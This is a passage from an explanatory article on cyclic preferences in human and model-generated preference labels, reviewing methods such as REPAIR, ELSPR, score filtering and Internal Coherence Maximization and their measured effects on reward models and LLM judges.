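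They then used the reward models to train a Llama assistant for three rounds and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, correcting for length:

| Reward model built on | Scalar score | Hybrid | Hybrid, circular part phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.1% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Llama | 40.6% | 40.6% | 41.9% |

With the Llama reward model, using the circular part at full strength made no difference. The best results came from leaving it out of the first round and then phasing it in. Even in the last round, its weight was 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the ranking part. The experiment gives some support for keeping a circular part, but more for relying mainly on the ranking.

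Ignoring a real cycle can also cost money. Singh and Davidov analysed the 2022–23 English Premier League season and found three cycles of three teams each. If those cycles are real, someone who knew about them could make nine one-unit bets against a bookmaker who assumed transitivity by setting the odds from a ranking, and expect to win 19.5 units. But more than half of the profit comes from a single fixture, Leicester City against Manchester City, and each pair of teams played only twice, so placing the bets would be unwise.

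### When the labeller has to pick

Cycles can also come from labelling forms that have no "neither" button.

Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives an example in which having no preference is reasonable. A voter compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each. On three of the criteria, X is better on two issues and Y is better on the third, which is a different issue each time. On the other two criteria, Y is better on every issue. X wins three to two if the voter counts by criterion. But Y is ahead on three of the five criteria for every issue, so Y wins all three if the voter counts by issue. A voter who finds both methods sensible has a reason to choose each candidate and no overall preference.

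Forced picks can produce a cycle. Suppose a labeller compares three drafts of the email to the professor. Draft A is thorough but blunt. Draft A+ is the same email with a typo corrected. Draft C is warm but leaves out the new date. The labeller is sure that A+ is better than A but can't rank C against either. If the labeller flips a coin for each comparison with C, the labels will form a cycle one time in four: A+ over A, A over C, and C over A+.

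Only the label "A+ over A" reflects a real judgment. A program that breaks the cycle by deleting one of the three labels at random will delete that one a third of the time.

Labellers may also settle hard comparisons in a systematic way. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found in 1974 that people give a feature more weight when they have scores on it for both options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit show how this could lead to a cycle among three students:

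| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | No grade |
| Y | B | No grade | A |
| Z | No grade | A | B |

Suppose each pair of students among X, Y and Z has grades in only one shared subject. Someone who relies on that subject prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history, and Z to X on maths. Repeating the questions would produce the same cycle, so the useful step is to get the missing grades. Similarly, a labeller may need facts about two responses that the form doesn't show.

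A "neither" button would remove the cycle among the emails, leaving one real label and two pairs without a winner. But labellers might press it because two responses are nearly equal, like the coffee drinker's neighbouring cups, a pattern Armstrong (1951) also described in *Utility and the theory of welfare*. They might also press it because the responses differ in ways they can't weigh, as C and A do. The form should therefore offer both "about equally good" and "I can't compare these".

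The developer also has to keep the training method from turning "I can't compare these" back into a ranking. Suppose labellers prefer A+ to A 90% of the time but can't compare either with C, and the developer records each comparison with C as half a win for each side. A Bradley-Terry model will put C midway between the other two. It will predict that A+ beats C 64% of the time, although labellers couldn't compare them, and that A+ beats A 76% of the time instead of 90%. Leaving the incomparable pairs out of the scalar model's training data avoids this.

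A new button won't necessarily reduce cycles with every labeller. When Xu and colleagues let a language model judge declare ties, it produced more cycles. With people, asking "Who would each of these suit?" as a follow-up may be more useful than the button. A student worried about seeming rude might want C, while one who needs the new date confirmed might want A+. An assistant that learned this could ask the student which matters more.

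## What happens to models when transitivity is imposed on their training labels?

Models trained on labels without cycles produce fewer cycles themselves, but it is much less clear that they judge better. In the published experiments, their agreement with people rises a little, stays level or falls a little. Researchers who impose transitivity mostly give practical reasons, such as cleaner training data and judges that can sort a list.

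### Replacing the labels

Liu and colleagues, in *Aligning with Logic*, call their method REPAIR. They note that labellers usually agree with one another only 60% to 80% of the time, and that earlier work found contradictory labels make preferences slower to learn. They suspected that such labels also teach models to contradict themselves. REPAIR has four steps:

1. For each summary, subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of comparisons it took part in.
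2. Rank the summaries by the result.
3. Replace the original labels with the ones that the ranking implies, including some for pairs that nobody compared.
4. If desired, add the same comparisons with the question reversed, so that the model also learns to say which summary is worse.

The team used 14,800 of the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. These had hardly any cycles to remove, since 98.4% of sampled sets of five summaries contained none. The researchers therefore flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered that figure to 87.6%, and then applied REPAIR, which produced 30,900 labels and no cycles. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, on the flipped and the repaired labels:

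| Training labels | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

Training on the flipped labels, which still contained cycles, made the model's judgments much more transitive. Removing the cycles from the labels increased transitivity by another 3.5 points and did not change agreement with people.

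This was a favourable test for the idea that transitive labels are more accurate, because the added errors were random and the underlying labels were nearly transitive. Fitting a ranking should help most under those conditions. The result may have been flat because training on thousands of labels already averages out random flips, leaving little for REPAIR to correct. The experiment can't show what REPAIR does to real labels, because Liu and colleagues report no model trained on the unflipped labels.

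The repaired dataset was also twice as large as the flipped one. When the researchers cut it to the same size, transitivity still rose, from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. They attributed the fall to information lost in the cut. It may also be due to chance, since agreement for the model with no extra training varied from 64.3% in the first set of results to 62.9% in this one. The gain in transitivity was more consistent, at roughly 3 to 6 points in every version they tried, including one on search results that GPT-3.5 had ranked.

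The choice of ranking method matters too. Suppose the labels are A over B, B over C and C over D. B and C have each won once and lost once, so REPAIR ranks them equally, and the labeller's preference for B over C is lost. The Elo system from chess can instead add a preference that no labeller expressed. If A beats B and then C, Elo ranks C above B, but it would rank B above C if the two matches had come in the other order.

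### Deleting labels

A developer can avoid inventing labels by only deleting them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, wanted more reliable judge models. Many small judges learn from the verdicts of a larger model, and the researchers suspected that they pick up its cycles along the way. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compare answers from 14 models to the questions in AlpacaEval, with each pair in both orders. Then they filtered its verdicts:

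1. For each pair, draw an arrow from the loser to the winner. If the two orders gave different verdicts, draw arrows both ways.
2. Find the cyclic groups, meaning sets of answers in which the arrows lead from every answer to every other.
3. Inside each group, erase the arrows and rank the answers by their total wins, with a tie where the totals are equal.
4. Keep the original labels that match the rebuilt ranking and delete the rest.

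ELSPR kept about 80% of the labels. It rebuilds a ranking from each answer's number of wins and drops the labels that don't match it. In a simple cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win, so the ranking is a three-way tie and all three labels are dropped. This avoids guessing which label was wrong, but the new judge learns nothing about how those three answers compare.

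The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the full and the filtered labels and tested it on answers from seven other models. Average non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, it fell from about 61% to 48%.

These figures measure the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, so they are not directly comparable with the lower cycle rates of 4% to 15% that other studies found for many judges. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except for preferring the worst to the best, all seven count. A strict cycle isn't necessary, because the coffee drinker's pattern of two ties and a preference also counts. For example, if the verdicts on A and B and on B and C change with the order in which the answers are shown, while A clearly beats C, all three answers count.

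The improvement depended on which labels were removed. To check whether training on less data would have the same effect, Yu and colleagues deleted 20% of the labels at random. When they trained and tested models on questions from the same source, non-transitivity averaged 59.9% with all the labels, 60.1% after random deletion and 46.7% after ELSPR.

The improvement from ELSPR's filtering may come partly from reduced position bias rather than from transitivity. When the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the two labels could not both match the rebuilt ranking, so ELSPR deleted at least one of them. The filter therefore removes failures of asymmetry as well as cycles. A control that deleted only the order-dependent labels would separate the two effects.

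The models' average agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. The gain ranged from 0 to 1.2 points across the five sets of training questions, but all five models were tested on the same 650 or so questions, so the five results aren't independent. Yu and colleagues don't report human agreement for random deletion. The larger model that supplied the labels agreed with people slightly more often than the resulting models did (68.9%), but it was less consistent, with 68% of its answers in cyclic groups.

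When the judge could declare ties, the filter lowered non-transitivity on four of the five question sets but raised it on the fifth, from 83.2% to 85.9%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that cycles can have causes other than bad data. A judge may be unable to tell similar answers apart, or may prefer whichever answer wins on more qualities. ELSPR deletes the labels in either case.

### Filtering by score

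Skywork AI, a Chinese company, filters labels on a far larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues first trained a Bradley-Terry reward model over eight rounds, each time looking for new pairs similar to those the model had misjudged. They then used the model to filter tens of millions of existing preference pairs, keeping a pair without relabeling it if the model confidently scored the recorded winner higher.

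Pairs that pass this check can't form a cycle, because they all follow the same scores. The final reward models are also scalar, so they can't reproduce any cycle that remains among their 26 million training pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter version outperformed every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence for imposing transitivity, because the pipeline also included human checks, better instructions for the labelling models, and much more data. Some labels that the scores contradict may even be right, because the pipeline writes a separate labelling guideline for each pair, and two labels about the same response may therefore rest on different standards.

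### Inferring comparisons nobody made

Rodemann and colleagues argue for building in transitivity, partly on the basis of money pumps. They propose inferring later comparisons from a labeller's earlier answers. This produces the transitive hull, which consists of the recorded labels plus every label that follows from them by transitivity.

Inferring labels by transitivity saves work, but it can also spread a mistake. Suppose the true ranking of three summaries is A > B > C. The labeller wrongly prefers C to A and rightly prefers A to B, so the developer wrongly infers that C is better than B. If the labeller had compared B with C directly, they would probably have chosen B, which would have completed a cycle and shown that at least one label was wrong. With the inferred label, the data instead form a consistent ranking, C > A > B, that puts the worst summary first.

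How often this happens depends on which pairs the developer asks about. Suppose the labeller is right 90% of the time on every pair, with independent errors:

| Pairs asked | Chance that the third label can be inferred | Accuracy of the inferred label |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 82% | 99% |
| A with B, A with C | 18% | 50% |
| A with C, B with C | 18% | 50% |

Inferred labels in the first row are very accurate, because they are wrong only if both answers were wrong. In the other two rows, the pairs share the best or the worst summary, and the developer can infer a label only if exactly one answer was wrong. The developer doesn't know which summary is in the middle, so a fair comparison assumes that the pairs are chosen at random. Inferred labels are then right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for labels that the developer asks for.

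One error can do more damage in a longer list. Say a developer has 15 responses in the correct order and wants to place a new one that is better than all of them. An efficient method is to compare it with the eighth, then with the middle response of whichever half remains, and so on. If the labeller gets the first comparison wrong and the next three right, the new response lands in ninth place. That one error produces eight wrong labels, seven of them for pairs the labeller never compared.

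### A constraint that stops at asymmetry

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) relies more heavily on consistency than any of these methods, but it doesn't impose transitivity on preferences. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a method for tasks that people can't judge reliably. A pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, labels a dataset and then trains on its own labels.

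For preferences, each item is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the model labels true or false. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model has already learned. For example, a model that has labelled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true can predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true.

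A model can score well on mutual predictability by labeling every claim true, because each label is then very easy to predict from the rest. Suppose a dataset has 100 claims, and the model can predict each label with 99% probability if they are all true, but with only 80% probability if they reflect real judgments. The log probabilities then add up to about −1 for the useless labels and −22 for the useful ones, so the useless labels score higher.

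Asymmetry closes the loophole. The dataset contains each comparison in both directions, and only one of the two claims can be true. A penalty isn't always enough, though. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which turns the two sums into about −50 and −1,116. Labelling all 100 claims true creates 50 contradictions. Even if the formula counts each one twice, the useless labels still win, with −150. In practice, too, the researchers found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

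1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often for bigger falls and later in the search.

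Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels were 77.0% accurate at checking maths solutions and 90.9% accurate at spotting common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on the benchmarks' correct labels. On Alpaca, a dataset of preferences between two responses, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM without the consistency rule. Accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, where the rule concerned contradictory answers. On Alpaca the rule was crucial, because without it the model almost always ended up giving every claim the same label. The researchers attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability and regard the consistency rule as protection against this kind of collapse.

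That purpose doesn't require transitivity, because asymmetry already makes it impossible to label everything true. Alpaca also has only two responses to each query, so it can't contain a cycle.

The same paper gives an example of labels that are consistent but unreliable. Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and said which author was more likely to be the man. Nobody gave contradictory answers about a pair, but only 60% of the labels were correct. ICM reached about 80% under the same consistency requirement, so the requirement can't explain the 20-point difference.

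ICM's labels can be coherent but useless. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

One result suggests that coherence has some value beyond accuracy. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly distributed errors. Models shown ICM's labels did substantially better than models shown these. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. This supports using labels that follow one idea, which is a much stronger condition than having no cycles.

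The team also trained an assistant from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that people still have to describe the task or write the principles, because the method gives them limited control over the resulting model.

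### How much does the consistency rule do?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler combinations of ICM's components. In one, the model labelled each item separately, the researchers made the labels consistent, and the model trained on them, with new labels as training went on. On Alpaca and the maths task, this worked almost as well as training on the correct labels, but on the misconceptions task it did not.

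Enforcing consistency can improve labels. When two answers to a maths problem conflict, the consistency rule implies that at least one of their labels is wrong, but not which one. The researchers therefore marked as true only the answer in which the model was more confident. This works when the model tends to be more confident in correct answers.

Imposing transitivity could work in the same way if a developer reversed the label with the lowest confidence score in each cycle. But that depends on the scores being good, and none of these experiments tests this method.

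Some of the successes may also reflect the benchmarks more than the methods. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label brought its score within a point of its score with correct examples. On the misconceptions task, the consistency rule used the answer key to determine which responses must share a label, so one obviously false answer could reveal that others were false too.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, its labels for Alpaca reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. Without correct labels to check against, a user would not know when to stop. ICM also takes a lot of compute because each step reconsiders every label so far, and labelling 256 items took hours on four high-end processors. The simpler methods were much faster, but most didn't improve with more than ten times as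 much data, while training on correct labels gained about ten points.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgments. Results were weakest on the task most like preference labelling, choosing the more pleasant of two experiences, where the same model rose only from 52% to 60%.

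### Where the accuracy comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work when they do. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a closely related quantity. Favouring coherent answers means preferring labels that a model can describe briefly, which is a standard way to stop a learner from fitting noise.

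The guarantee on accuracy is provably best when the probabilities come from the closest available approximation to the process that generates the true answers. For language models, that is usually the pretrained model. The correct answers must already be probable under the model. Coherence helps bring out what the model has learned, but if the model has learned something false, the most coherent labels may be false too.

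Transitivity supplies much less information than this, since even a ranking that gets every comparison backwards satisfies it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when another feature of the data is more salient to a model than the truth. It does not test ICM, but it includes a method that needs less compute, feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples, and had previously produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

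One test mixed maths problems with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but all the methods tested were about equally confident on both. Preference data contain many comparisons like the political ones, where neither response is clearly better. A method that optimizes only for coherence may turn them into firm labels.

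### Sorting and stability

Sorting is the most direct practical reason to want a transitive judge. Merge sort, a standard algorithm, splits a list in two, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the items at the front. When one item wins, the algorithm places it ahead of everything left in the other half without further comparisons, which is safe only if the judge is transitive. Skipping those comparisons lets the algorithm rank 100 responses with at most 573 comparisons, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

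In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues tested a version of merge sort in which a language model makes the comparisons. Their judges ranked summaries by coherence, and the last column shows how closely the rankings matched those of people, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Sets of five without a cycle | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 0.28 |
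| Phi-3-mini | 65.6% | 92.8% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 82.5% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 91.0% | 0.38 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8% | 96.2% | 0.39 |

The researchers point out that Phi-3-mini produced a marginally better ranking than GPT-3.5-turbo and was more transitive, though it agreed with people slightly less often. But across all five judges, accuracy on single pairs predicts ranking quality much better than transitivity does. Mistral-7B, for example, had the second-highest transitivity and the worst ranking.

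The experiment with GPT-3.5's search rankings better supports the sorting argument. Training on repaired labels raised the match between the sorted list and the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61, although accuracy on pairs barely changed. The model trained on them also depended less on the order of the options, so transitivity may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, a developer who plans to sort with a judge has a reason to train it on consistent labels.

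Another reason is stability. Liu and colleagues asked models the same questions ten times, with some randomness in their answers, and found that the more transitive models gave steadier answers. Low transitivity could therefore be an easily measured warning sign of an erratic judge. But a steady judge makes fewer slips, and so fewer cycles. If that explains the correlation, removing cycles from the training labels may not make the judge steadier. Agreement with people correlated with a different property, giving the same verdict when the order of the options is swapped.

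Accuracy and transitivity can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers had Llama 2 13B reason before comparing summaries, its agreement with people rose from 58.3% to 66.6%, while the share of sets without a cycle fell from 86.6% to 55.8%. With reasoning, DeepSeek's V2 chat model gained about two points of agreement and lost nearly 14 of transitivity. For most of the other models, reasoning reduced transitivity without improving agreement. A developer who chose between the two versions of Llama 2 by counting cycles would have picked the less accurate one.
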